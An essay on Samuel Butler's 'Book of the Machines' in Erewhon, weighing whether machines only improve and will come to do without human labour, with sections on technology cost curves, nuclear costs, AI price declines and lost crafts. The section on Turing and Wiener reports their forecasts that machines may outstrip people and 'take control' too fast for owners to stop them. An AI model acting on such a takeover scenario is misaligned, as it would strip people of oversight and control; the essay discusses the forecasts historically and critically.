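# The Erewhon argument that machines only improve and will come to do without human labour

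## Butler's argument and what the text says

The English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) published his satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872. Its narrator, a young sheep farmer, crosses a mountain range in an unnamed colony and finds a country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machinery. Chapters XXIII to XXV contain the narrator's translation of "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them. Its unnamed author, an Erewhonian philosopher, holds that machines develop much as living species do, but far faster. He warns that unless people act in time, they will become to machines what dogs and horses are to people.

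Readers can easily take two claims from these chapters. The ratchet premise, named after the toothed wheel that turns only one way, is that machines improve and do not go back to earlier, inferior designs. The independence claim is that machines will eventually run, repair, improve and reproduce themselves without human labour. Either could be true without the other. Machines could keep improving for ever and still need people to dig the ore, and a self-sufficient population of machines could stagnate or decay.

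### From a newspaper letter to a novel

Butler landed in New Zealand in October 1859, at about the time Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and read the book there while farming sheep. On 20 December 1862 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his dialogue explaining it. Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints the dialogue along with some of his correspondence with Darwin. Darwin did not know who had written the dialogue, but he praised its "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory and sent it to a magazine editor in the hope of a reprint. Butler learned from the theory that offspring inherit slight variations, and that competition for food and space preserves the helpful ones. Over enough time, these small inherited steps can turn a very simple form into a very complicated one.

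Butler was not quite the first to apply the idea to technology. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about evolving machines, points to an 1860 passage by the American botanist Asa Gray, who wrote of boats as if they were species. The ones less suited to any particular purpose, he wrote, slowly go out of use and become extinct.

Butler went much further in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that *The Press* printed on 13 June 1863 over the signature "Cellarius". He begins with the lever, moves to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, and asks where such rapid development will end. He answers that people are making their own successors. By 1865 he had changed at least his public position. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, which *The Press* printed on 29 July of that year, he dismisses the view of "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself. He writes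 that it is a mistake to treat machines as animals and expect them to triumph, and that they are better understood as extra limbs of the human body.

Both views went into *Erewhon*. In a 1901 preface, Butler explains that he rewrote and enlarged the 1863 letter for a London paper, the *Reasoner*, in July 1865, then rewrote it again for the novel. The theory that machines are extra limbs became the reply of a second Erewhonian writer, but the country decides against him.

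Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the shift in Butler's argument. In 1863 machines are a rival species, and in 1865 they are extensions of the body that on the whole do people good. By 1872 humans and machines are evolving together, with the machines living like parasites on the human taste for material comfort. That outline is right, but it does not always distinguish between the novel's speakers, and the distinction matters. For instance, Taylor and Dorin attribute to Butler himself a worry that the defender of machines expresses in the novel, that machines will let human bodies degenerate. The other speakers are the narrator, the philosopher, and a group of people whom the philosopher quotes in order to reject their views.

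### The argument in steps

The philosopher never sets out his case in order. He argues largely by rhetorical question, and the narrator skips pages he finds too obscure to translate. The summary below puts the argument in sequence.

1. **Machines change far faster than animals.** Suppose, the philosopher proposes, that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and then look at what machines have done in the last thousand. Nothing in the history of the human body moved at that pace. He calls this the most alarming feature of the case and apologises for repeating it so often.

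2. **Machines inherit improvements.** A builder copies an earlier machine and alters it, so a good alteration passes to the next generation of machines. In 1863 Butler named what does the work of natural selection here: a machine's usefulness to people. In 1872 the philosopher adds that builders keep the improvements that help a machine cope with emergencies.

3. **People who use inferior machines lose out.** Animals progress because they struggle with one another. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them. Anyone who stops encouraging the good machines and destroying the bad is "left behind in the race of competition", which means discomfort and perhaps death.

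4. **Machines already feed and regulate themselves.** A spade or a plough "eats" only through the stomach of the man or horse that moves it, whereas a steam engine burns its own fuel. It also oils itself, signals to its attendants when it wants something, and controls its own speed through a governor, a device that adjusts the supply of steam.

5. **Machines already take part in making machines.** Very few machines exist that other machines did not help to produce. No steam engine ever made another steam engine, but each of its parts has its own special "breeders", and putting the parts together is one more department of the same system.

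6. **So machines may one day supersede people.** Give them a hundred thousand years of accumulated progress at the present rate and, unless people wake up to the danger, they will be the higher form of life.

A reader in 1872 could check steps 1 to 3 against the workshops and railways of the time. Steps 4 and 5 mix observation with redescription. The engine burns its own coal, but the philosopher himself lists the stokers, colliers, pitmen, coal merchants, train drivers and ships' crews who bring the coal to it, and he calls them an army of servants. An animal that depended on so many others to bring its food would not count as feeding itself.

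Step 6 is an extrapolation that depends on a premise missing from the list, that people will let the process continue. The philosopher has reasons to fear that they will. He writes that people currently believe it is in their interest to breed better machines, and that the servant becomes the master by steps too small to notice. Another reason comes from the people who are content to live under machines, whose view he reports only to reject. They hold that most of mankind will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. The comparison with animals does not support these claims about human behaviour, and they do not need its support.

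Much of the treatise concerns a separate question, whether machines will become conscious. In the opening chapter of *The Book of the Machines* the philosopher asks whether anyone looking at the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, could have guessed that consciousness would arise there. He says that a mollusc has little consciousness and that a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window as if it knew what it wanted. None of the six steps depends on machines being conscious. An unconscious machine could displace a worse one, and an unconscious factory could in principle reproduce itself.

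### The ratchet premise is a reconstruction

No sentence in *Erewhon* states that machines never regress. The closest comes at the end of chapter XXIV, where the philosopher writes that "there seem no limits to the results of accumulated improvements". The sentence adds a condition, "if they are allowed to descend with modification from generation to generation". Both "seem" and "if" qualify the claim, which is about how far improvement can go, so it does not rule out setbacks along the way.

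In the 1862 dialogue, Butler's spokesman for Darwin argued that nobody can assign "any limit to variability", to explain why there are so many species and why they will go on diverging to the end of time. Ten years later, in *Erewhon*, the claim had become that *improvement* has no limit. Darwin's theory does not support this change, because competition preserves whatever suits the circumstances, which may include a parasite's loss of its eyes.

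The watch is the other passage that sounds like a ratchet. Watches descend from the cumbrous clocks that came before them, the philosopher observes, and are "no deterioration" from them; one day they may replace clocks altogether, and clocks will then be as extinct as the ichthyosaurs. In context he is answering a worry about size. The largest reptiles left smaller descendants, and he expects large machines to do the same, so he has to show that a smaller machine need not be a worse one. The extinction of clocks is something that "may" happen, in 1872 as in 1863. (A century and a half later there are still plenty of clocks.)

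One phrase in chapter XXV runs against these passages. Summarising a long digression on the families of machines, which he never had time to translate, the narrator says that its author "pointed out tendencies to reversion". In the biology of the day, reversion meant the reappearance of an ancestor's trait in a later generation. The narrator gives no mechanical example of this. The only case he describes, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, is not a reversion but a useless remnant of the base on which early pipes stood. Butler added the phrase about reversion; the corresponding passage of the 1863 letter mentions only connecting links and rudimentary organs.

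The 1863 letter uses stronger language than the novel. Butler writes that the upshot is "simply a question of time", and that no truly philosophic person can doubt that machines will one day hold the real supremacy over the world. He calls this outcome certain but is less sure about the path to it. In a footnote he compares human selection, which picks out machines, with natural selection. Human selection works faster, he says, but nature's is surer: "Man may make mistakes; in the long run nature never does so." If people select the machines and make mistakes, a worse machine can sometimes win.

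In *Lucubratio Ebria* Butler allows that progress can stop completely. Where people fail to invent new mechanical limbs, he writes, a civilisation becomes as fixed as that of the ants, and he gives China as his example. The example is a Victorian prejudice, but the passage concedes that progress depends on people continuing to invent.

Taken together, the texts support the claim that improvements in machines generally accumulate as long as people use machines to compete and pass on their designs. The claim that machines only ever improve leaves out these conditions.

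### Three ways a ratchet can slip

Even the conditional claim can fail in several ways, and they call for different evidence.

A society loses knowledge when it can no longer make something it once made. Butler's philosopher considers this only as a total catastrophe. To show how much people depend on machines, he writes that if humanity lost every machine, every rag of clothing and all knowledge of mechanical laws, it would die out in six weeks, apart from a few miserable survivors. He does not ask whether a single craft could quietly disappear while the rest of a civilisation carried on.

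In design reversion, people who could use a newer design keep an older one or go back to it. Step 3 is Butler's safeguard against this, because competition is supposed to make the older machine too costly to keep. But competition only has this effect on people whose rivals own something better, in activities where the quality of the machine decides who wins, so it gives a household no reason to replace an old wall clock.

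The remaining possibility is that a society, or a group of states, deliberately gives up a technology it could have. The philosopher must think this possible, because he is asking for it, and in the novel his plea succeeds. In the 1863 letter, Butler demands the destruction of every machine and adds that if anyone calls this impossible, the objection itself proves that human servitude has begun. This is a good joke but a poor argument, because no reply could count against it.

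### Whether machines will still need people

The texts disagree on whether machines will come to do without human labour, and the 1863 letter contradicts itself within a page. Butler first says that machines will always need people to feed them, nurse them when they are out of order, bury them and help them give birth to their young, and that this last task "will remain always in our hands". A few lines later he says that machines will depend on people to reproduce only until their reproductive organs have developed "in a manner which we are hardly yet able to conceive". He then allows that such organs may eventually develop, because people have an interest in producing them.

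In the 1872 text, the philosopher leans towards the view that machines will become independent of human labour. He notes that the driver of one locomotive still has to hear the whistle of another, but he foresees a day when the machine will do its own hearing. He grants that machines have only the beginnings of a true reproductive system. But he says they had recently acquired a mouth and a stomach, and he sees no reason why reproduction should not advance as much.

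He also has an easier argument, but it works against him. When someone objects that machines reproduce only because people make them do so, he replies that people may be part of the machines' reproductive system, as a bee is part of a clover's. Machines already reproduce on that definition, but only because it counts human labour as part of the system, so it cannot help to show that the labour will ever become unnecessary.

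Chapter XXV contains the clearest statement that machines will go on needing people. On this view, machines will war among themselves eternally, "but they will still require man" to conduct the struggle for them, gather their food, tend them when they are sick, and help in reproducing and educating their young. They will therefore treat him well. The people in the novel who are content to live under machines reason this way, and the philosopher reports their argument in order to declare that he has nothing in common with anyone who makes it. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, quotes some of these lines as part of the philosopher's own case, which hides the disagreement.

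The philosopher objects to the dishonour of his race being surpassed by anything, but he never disputes the forecast that machines would still need human servants. Butler himself had made the reassuring arguments for accepting that servitude in 1863, writing as Cellarius, in nearly the same words and with the same comparison to well-treated horses and dogs. In Erewhon, published in 1872, he gave those arguments to the philosopher's opponents.

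The text describes two futures, one in which machines rule and people work for them, and another in which machines have no use for people. Human beings lose their supremacy in both, but only the second fulfils the claim that machines will come to do without human labour. The philosopher's alarm does not depend on which future arrives.

### Satire and analogy

Reviewers in 1872 took the machine chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May to correct this, calling the idea that machines will supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He said he had first worked it out "for mere fun" and put it in the novel to show how plausible an absurd proposition can become with a little ingenuity and some departure from scientific method. His target was "Butler's analogy", which the letter's editors identify as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). In that book, Joseph Butler compared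 God's government in the Bible with the order of nature to argue that both had the same author. Samuel Butler told Darwin he had kept the target hidden partly because the novel already carried as much heterodoxy as it would bear.

In the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler repeats the denial in public, writing that nothing could be further from his intention than to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. He hints at another book that deserves attack for its "specious misuse of analogy" but does not name it. In a letter of 30 May, he had told Darwin that the new preface would clear him of having intended any "villainy by the machines".

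These statements may understate how serious Butler was. He admired Darwin and feared he had offended him, so he had a motive to make light of the piece. He had also been rewriting it on and off for nine years, which suggests it was more than fun to him. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes a later memoir, *Unconscious Memory* (1880), in which Butler recalls wondering in earnest why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living. Gonçalves nevertheless describes the chapters as a satire of Darwin's theory. Atmore finds the novel less critical of Darwin than readers commonly suppose, and points out that Butler's quarrel with Darwin began at least ten years after the newspaper pieces. Atmore's dating fits the letters better, since they are admiring throughout. Butler probably believed Darwin's theory, did not believe that machines were about to take over, and was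 interested in the reasoning that led from one to the other for more than its humour.

Butler's intentions do not settle whether the argument is any good, since a sound argument can be made in jest. But in his letter to Darwin, he hints that the trick lies in the analogies.

That is where Atmore looks. He separates nine strands in the three chapters:

- the origin of consciousness
- habit
- the reduction of sensation to physical processes
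- communication between machines
- parasitism
- free will, in two versions
- analogy itself
- reproduction
- the counter-argument that machines are prosthetic limbs

An argument by analogy, in his definition, infers that two things alike in some respects are probably alike in others. In the most famous example, the theologian William Paley reasoned that animal bodies are complex like machines and therefore had a designer. Atmore argues that Butler accepted the likeness between animals and machines but drew the opposite conclusion. Because the likeness serves both conclusions equally well, it gives little support to either.

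Atmore also points out a contradiction in the philosopher's argument. The philosopher calls a broken-down engine "churlish" and says it refuses to work, as if it could choose, but elsewhere he says that neither engines nor engine drivers choose anything, because causes fix whatever they do. One of Atmore's charges seems unfair, though. He holds that the passage about the young earth denies the uniformity of nature, as if natural laws had changed when consciousness appeared. The philosopher claims only that an observer with no knowledge of physics would have failed to predict consciousness, and would have been wrong to rule it out. The real fault is that being unable to rule something out does not show that it will happen, and the philosopher gets from one to the other by asking another question.

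Of the six steps, this criticism weakens steps 4 and 5, where words such as "stomach" and "breeding" make a steam engine sound nearer to self-sufficiency than it was. It also weakens step 2, since machines inherit nothing unless somebody copies them. But most of Atmore's nine strands concern consciousness and the likeness between machines and living things, and none of them is the claim in step 3, that people with worse machines lose to people with better ones. That claim is about competition between human beings. It may be false, or true only in some trades and some centuries, but it does not rest on an analogy, so exposing the analogies does not refute it.

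### Turing and Wiener

Two founders of modern computing took the conclusion seriously and gave new reasons for it. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, according to his mother's recollection, which Gonçalves reports. Turing lists "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. The paper compares training a learning machine with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. Turing hopes the experimenter will be quicker than nature. Butler had drawn the same contrast in his 1863 footnote, but added that the quicker judge makes mistakes.

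Around 1951 Turing spoke on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argues that once machine thinking had started it would soon outstrip human powers, since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, therefore, people should expect them "to take control", in the way that Butler describes. In another broadcast that year he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, whereas the contented servants in *Erewhon* had thought ten thousand years was too soon.

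Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, invoked Butler twice in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complains that people had dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. He cites as a counterexample draughts (checkers) programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He adds that Butler's machines were less hazardous because they involved only power and no thinking. That is a fair description of the engines of 1872, though Butler's philosopher had already remarked that "sum-engines" calculate faster and more accurately than people.

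Wiener fears that a machine may act so fast that its owners understand what it is doing only when it is too late to stop it. He compares the problem to slavery, in which a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, although complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He writes that as machines work at a higher level, the dominance Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer".

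Both men kept Butler's forecast that machines would become supreme but gave different reasons for it. Neither relied on competition between users of better and worse machines, or supposed that machines would stop needing human work. Turing thought that intellectuals who feared for their jobs would probably have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

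## How machine improvements accumulate

Butler's philosopher claims that a good alteration passes from one machine to the next, but he says little about how this happens. Two later books, *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) by the historian George Basalla and *The Nature of Technology* (2009) by the economist W. Brian Arthur, describe the process in detail. Both borrow from Darwin and point out how machines differ from living things.

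### How one design leads to the next

Improvements accumulate through a cycle of four steps. People make variants of an existing thing, such as hammers with heads of different shapes and weights. Users and buyers adopt some variants and neglect others. Makers copy the favoured ones, and somebody records how to make them, in a drawing, a manual or the trained habits of a workshop. The next maker starts from that record instead of from nothing.

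The philosopher Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, checks Basalla's theory against the principles of evolutionary biology. The theory has counterparts for variation, inheritance and selection, the three principles Brey treats as central, but Brey calls the analogy weak because the remaining principles do not carry over. Machines have nothing like a gene, and people choose which variants to make and which to keep, whereas biological variation and selection are blind. Basalla compares the process to breeding animals and plants.

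Machines also differ from organisms in how easily they exchange parts. A wolf cannot inherit its eyes from an eagle, but an engineer can take a component from one machine and build it into another. This is central to Arthur's theory of combinatorial evolution. *The Nature of Technology* argues that inventors build new technologies from existing ones, and that some of these become components of later ones. *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an extract from the book, follows one such component, the triode vacuum tube. Over about four decades it became the key element in a succession of technologies that led to both radio and the modern computer.

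Arthur also tested the idea with a computer scientist. Their computer combined logic circuits at random and kept the useful ones as building blocks for further combinations (Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study [STIAS], 2019). The variation was blind, so improvements can accumulate without a clever designer, but they still require a test of usefulness and a store of past successes, both of which the experimenters supplied.

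Real inventors do better than chance. The computer scientist Alan Dix (2012), in a review titled *books*, retells Arthur's example of the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. The physicist Ernest Lawrence knew of a proposal to speed particles up with alternating current along a series of very long tubes. He also knew that a magnetic field bends a charged particle's path into a circle. By combining the two ideas, he could send the particles round repeatedly in a small space. Dix stresses that it was far from obvious that the ideas would fit together. He adds that an engineer can keep repairing a combination that does not work at first, whereas every intermediate stage in biological evolution has to be viable.

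Machine parts are also easier to copy than the features of living things. The drawing of a machine contains the drawing of each part, so an engineer can take out one part's drawing and use it for another machine. Genes do not correspond so neatly to single features, and a gene that lengthens the fingers will probably affect other features as well.

All this makes technical change faster than biological change, but also dependent on people at every step. Thomas Newcomen's steam pump dates from 1712, and James Watt's far more successful engine came some sixty years later. Dix argues that the missing ingredient was Watt's ingenuity. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose theory Brey also examines, says this dependence arises in copying. In his account, people pass on techniques, or instructions for doing something, and many artifacts are meaningless without them. These instructions exist only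 in people's minds and in records, and if both disappear, the next maker has nothing to start from.

The cycle also does not guarantee that the favoured variant is the better one. Basalla lists economic, military, social and cultural reasons for choosing an artifact, including fashions and fads. Where buyers care about price and performance, their choices should improve both, but how reliably this happens has to be measured.

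### Experience curves

Most measurements use cost, because it allows a comparison between things as different as transistors and beer. The oldest rule dates from 1936 and bears the name of its author, Wright. It links the cost of a product to the total number of units that people have made so far. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which applies the rule to fusion power, gives it as

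Y = aX^b

where Y is the average unit cost, X the cumulative number of units, a the cost of the first unit, and b a negative number. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^b, which engineers call the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, b is about −0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 1,024th about $11. The gains come ever more slowly, since the makers would have to produce another 1,024 units to save the next 20%.

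The other common rule is that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. It generalises Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that the two rules have made more accurate forecasts than several alternatives for about 60 technologies. Neither is clearly better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's rule only slightly more accurate, and the two usually err in the same direction by similar amounts.

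Moore's rule and Wright's rule agree so often because the output of most technologies on record has grown roughly exponentially, so it doubles at regular intervals. A product with a 20% learning rate whose cumulative output doubles every two and a quarter years gets about 10% cheaper a year, which fits both rules. The rules would diverge if production slowed, because under Moore's rule the cost keeps falling with time, while under Wright's rule improvement stops when production stops. Wright's rule is closer to Butler's condition that machines improve if people allow them to go on descending with modification.

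### Progress as a random walk

Both rules draw a smooth curve, and real costs jump about. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, deal with the jumps by treating the natural logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is its average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology. The last term, n(t), is a random shock that averages zero, and its standard deviation K is the volatility. Earlier forecasters usually fitted a trend line and assumed that cost returned to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, cost has no tendency to return to the line, so if a shortage doubles the cost, the decline resumes from the doubled level. Cost can therefore rise or fall in any year, and the model predicts progress only because the average change is negative.

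From 33 yearly changes up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimate that the logarithm of the cost of solar photovoltaic modules changes by an average of −0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The cost therefore rises in a given year only if the change is more than 0.10 ÷ 0.15 = 0.67 standard deviations above average, which has a probability of 25% under a normal distribution.

Over ten years the drift adds up to −1.0. The shocks partly cancel one another, so their standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, to 0.15 × √10 = 0.47. The cost ends above its starting point only if the combined shock exceeds 2.1 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2%. The median forecast is 37% of the original cost.

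The same arithmetic on some of Farmer and Lafond's other estimates gives very different odds:

| Technology | Drift per year | Volatility | Chance of a higher cost after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2% | practically none |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 25% | 2% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% | about 20% |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | 72% | 97% |

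These odds slightly understate the uncertainty, because the true drift can only be estimated and because, in the data, good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones. Farmer and Lafond's full formula allows for both and raises the ten-year risk for solar modules from 2% to about 8%. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%.

They also tested the method by hindcasting. For 53 technologies, they picked past dates, used only the few years of data before each one, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

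Solar modules have since supplied a test of their own. They cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, so the median forecast for 2023 was about $0.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical 2023 cost of $260 per kilowatt, or $0.26 per watt. (Their figure is in 2020 dollars and the forecast in 2013 dollars, so modules beat the forecast by a little more than it appears.)

Even for the fastest-improving technologies, it is normal for costs to rise in some years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have more volatile costs. On their fitted line, a technology with a drift of −0.50 has a volatility of about 0.40, and its cost would still rise in roughly one year out of ten. The tendency to improve is therefore much stronger over a decade than over a single year. Its strength varies by technology, and a few technologies show no such tendency.

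### Coal and nuclear power

Butler's steam engines burned coal, which has not become cheaper in the long run. Farmer and Lafond note that its price in the United States, adjusted for inflation, was about the same when they wrote as in 1890. In between, it varied by a factor of about three. With colleagues, they also looked at more than a hundred minerals and found that none changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century.

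American coal-fired power stations became much more efficient and then stopped improving. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs their costs from 1882 to 2006. The first stations turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. The average rose more than tenfold over the next eighty years, then stayed at 32–34% for about half a century. The steam cycle in a typical modern plant has a theoretical limit of around 46%, and losses in boilers, turbines and other equipment reduce that by nearly a third. Raising efficiency further requires hotter, higher-pressure steam and more expensive materials, and the gains shrink. European and Japanese plants kept improving, so American operators stopped because better machines were not worth the price, not because they had reached an absolute limit.

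The cost of building the plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. McNerney and colleagues attribute the rise at least partly to pollution controls. A plant that costs more but poisons fewer people is not an inferior machine, so the rise in cost does not by itself contradict the ratchet premise. Cost data do not capture such changes in quality. Television sets, for example, improved greatly, but the data recorded only their price.

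Nuclear power is the clearest case of costs rising as people gained experience. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that between the 1960s and the 2000s, construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and nearly doubled in France. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) calls this pattern "negative learning" and also reports it in Japan, Canada, West Germany and India, but not in South Korea. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

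Tighter safety requirements explain part of the increase, so here too the price overstates the decline. But the way people built the reactors also broke the cycle of copying, because a builder who starts from an incomplete or constantly changing plan can reuse very little from the previous reactor. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) describes how American regulators ordered design changes in the 1970s and 1980s while plants were under construction. Recent Western projects have begun building with much of the design unfinished. The result was rework and low labour productivity, and wages took up a growing share of the cost.

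China's record supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that its construction costs had halved by the early 2000s. Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025), a summary of the same research, credits standardised designs, domestic production of components and a coordinated industrial policy. Reactors in China and the West use the same physics, so negative learning comes from how some countries organised the work, though it can still last for half a century.

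### What the cost records leave out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, crude oil and petrol. This suited their purpose, which was to forecast technologies that were improving. The 53 they used to test their model are therefore not evidence that technologies generally improve, because they were selected for having improved.

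Most of the technologies are still improving when the missing 13 are restored. Only nuclear power and crude oil had a positive estimated drift in price, and several of the other exclusions had short records in which a slow improvement would be hard to detect. But the full list of 66 is a poor sample, because Farmer and Lafond selected technologies mainly by whether data were available. People seldom record prices year after year for a product that nobody buys. A device that failed within three years, or a craft that dwindled before anyone kept statistics, would not be on the list.

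The sample also leans heavily towards industrial chemicals. Much of that data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so the series stop just before the oil embargo of 1973 pushed up energy prices. Farmer and Lafond checked their results by discarding half the technologies at random, and little changed. The results therefore don't depend on a handful of technologies, but this check cannot correct for technologies missing from the collection.

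The bias makes progress look more universal than it is, though nobody knows by how much. It has less effect on the narrower conclusion that a technology usually gets cheaper if people keep making and buying it in large quantities.

### Whether the trends last

A long decline in a machine's cost can stop when one component of that cost does not fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer assembled about 20,000 data points on solar and onshore wind power and separated the price of the equipment from the other costs of getting it running, such as installation and permits. For solar power, both have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades. They suggest this may be because turbines became cheaper per unit of power largely by growing bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to put up. Solar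 panels, by contrast, have stayed much the same size.

If both patterns continue, a megawatt-hour of electricity will cost about $8 from solar and about $43 from wind in 2050. Wind will never cost much less than $35, however cheap the turbines become. The solar forecast also depends on which rule is right. At recent growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Under Wright's rule, slower growth means costs fall more slowly, and solar would cost $12 to $15 in 2050.

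Computer chips show a similar split. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) points out that clock frequency, power and the speed of a single thread of instructions have levelled off or slowed sharply after decades of growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes and criticises the response of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil to such plateaus. He grants that each technology follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening, but he holds that a new technology takes over each time and that the series as a whole keeps accelerating. Such successions have happened, but Kurzweil turns the pattern into a law and eventually into the purpose of the universe. Past successions do not guarantee that a successor will be ready when the current technology flattens.

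The fastest decline currently on record is in the price of using AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In the random walk, that is a drift of about −2.6, compared with −0.10 for solar modules. The price of answering questions on a PhD-level science exam with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

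Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that they fall by a factor of five to ten a year. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the score, with doubts that the fastest drops would persist. The comparison with other technologies is also rough. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI's series for computing stops in 2001 and its series for electricity in 1973, and its AI prices from before 2023 are extrapolations.

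The method of measurement also favours a downward trend, because the lowest price for reaching a given score can rise only if a company withdraws a model or raises its price. Prices can also fall because a seller accepts losses, as well as because the technology improves.

Even so, a fall of several hundredfold in 18 months is far too large to be due to such effects alone. It is less clear whether prices will keep falling this fast. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The overall rate of decline therefore depends on a steady supply of new abilities whose prices have yet to fall, and these are becoming more expensive to create. The cost of training the most advanced models is rising 3.5-fold a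 year, according to Epoch AI (2026).

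## How technical knowledge is lost

Copying keeps the knowledge of how to make machines from being lost. A technique survives only if newcomers learn it at least as fast as the people who know it retire or die.

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello brought the image of a ratchet into the study of culture in the early 1990s. He used the term "ratchet effect" to describe how people improve on what their predecessors made and pass on the result, until a tool is better than anything one person could have invented alone. Tomasello thought inventing was easier than passing inventions on faithfully. Other apes also find clever ways to use sticks and stones, but he thought they copy one another too loosely for improvements to last.

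Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2025 that other animals also accumulate improvements, but that human culture is unusual in being open-ended, with no built-in point at which the accumulation stops. If so, good copying can preserve a technology without improving it for ever. Butler's philosopher, who saw no limits to accumulated improvement, depended on both good copying and endless improvement.

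How well people copy depends on what they can see. Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2012), in *Social Learners Require Process Information to Outperform Individual Learners*, put 120 people in groups of five at networked computers and gave them 15 attempts to build a virtual fishing net. The order of the steps mattered, so a player who added another rope before knotting two that crossed got a worse net, even if it looked the same. Some players saw only their teammates' scores, some could also look at the finished nets, and others could follow the construction step by step. Those who could follow the steps scored highest. Seeing the finished nets gave no statistically significant advantage over seeing scores alone.

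The same paper gives the real example of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who lost their older, knowledgeable members to an epidemic in 1820. They customarily buried the dead with their belongings, so the existing tools soon disappeared as well. For more than 40 years the survivors lived without kayaks, pronged fishing spears, or bows and arrows, which they remembered but did not know how to make.

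### How many learners a craft needs

The Polar Inuit lost their experts all at once, but a craft can also decay slowly because too few people practise it. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) worked out how many practitioners are needed to prevent this.

Suppose that N people practise a craft and every learner tries to copy the best of them. The copying loss, a, is how far the most common result falls short of the original. The spread, b, is how much the results differ between learners. When b is large, a few learners become better than their teacher through luck or experiment.

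Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577b above its peak, and the best of N people stands, on average, b × ln N above the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. If everyone copied the best person perfectly, average skill would therefore rise by b ln N in a generation. But copies fall short of the original by an average of a − 0.577b, since the lucky learners make up part of the loss. Subtracting this from the gain gives

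change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill rises if N is greater than exp(a/b − 0.577) and falls if N is smaller. For a craft with a/b = 7 the threshold is about 616 learners, and for one with a/b = 9 it is about 4,550. Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number by 2.7. The formula gives these results for a large and a small pool of learners:

| Difficulty (a/b) | Learners needed to keep skill steady | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
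|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9b | +2.3b |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9b | +0.3b |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9b | −0.7b |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1b | −1.7b |

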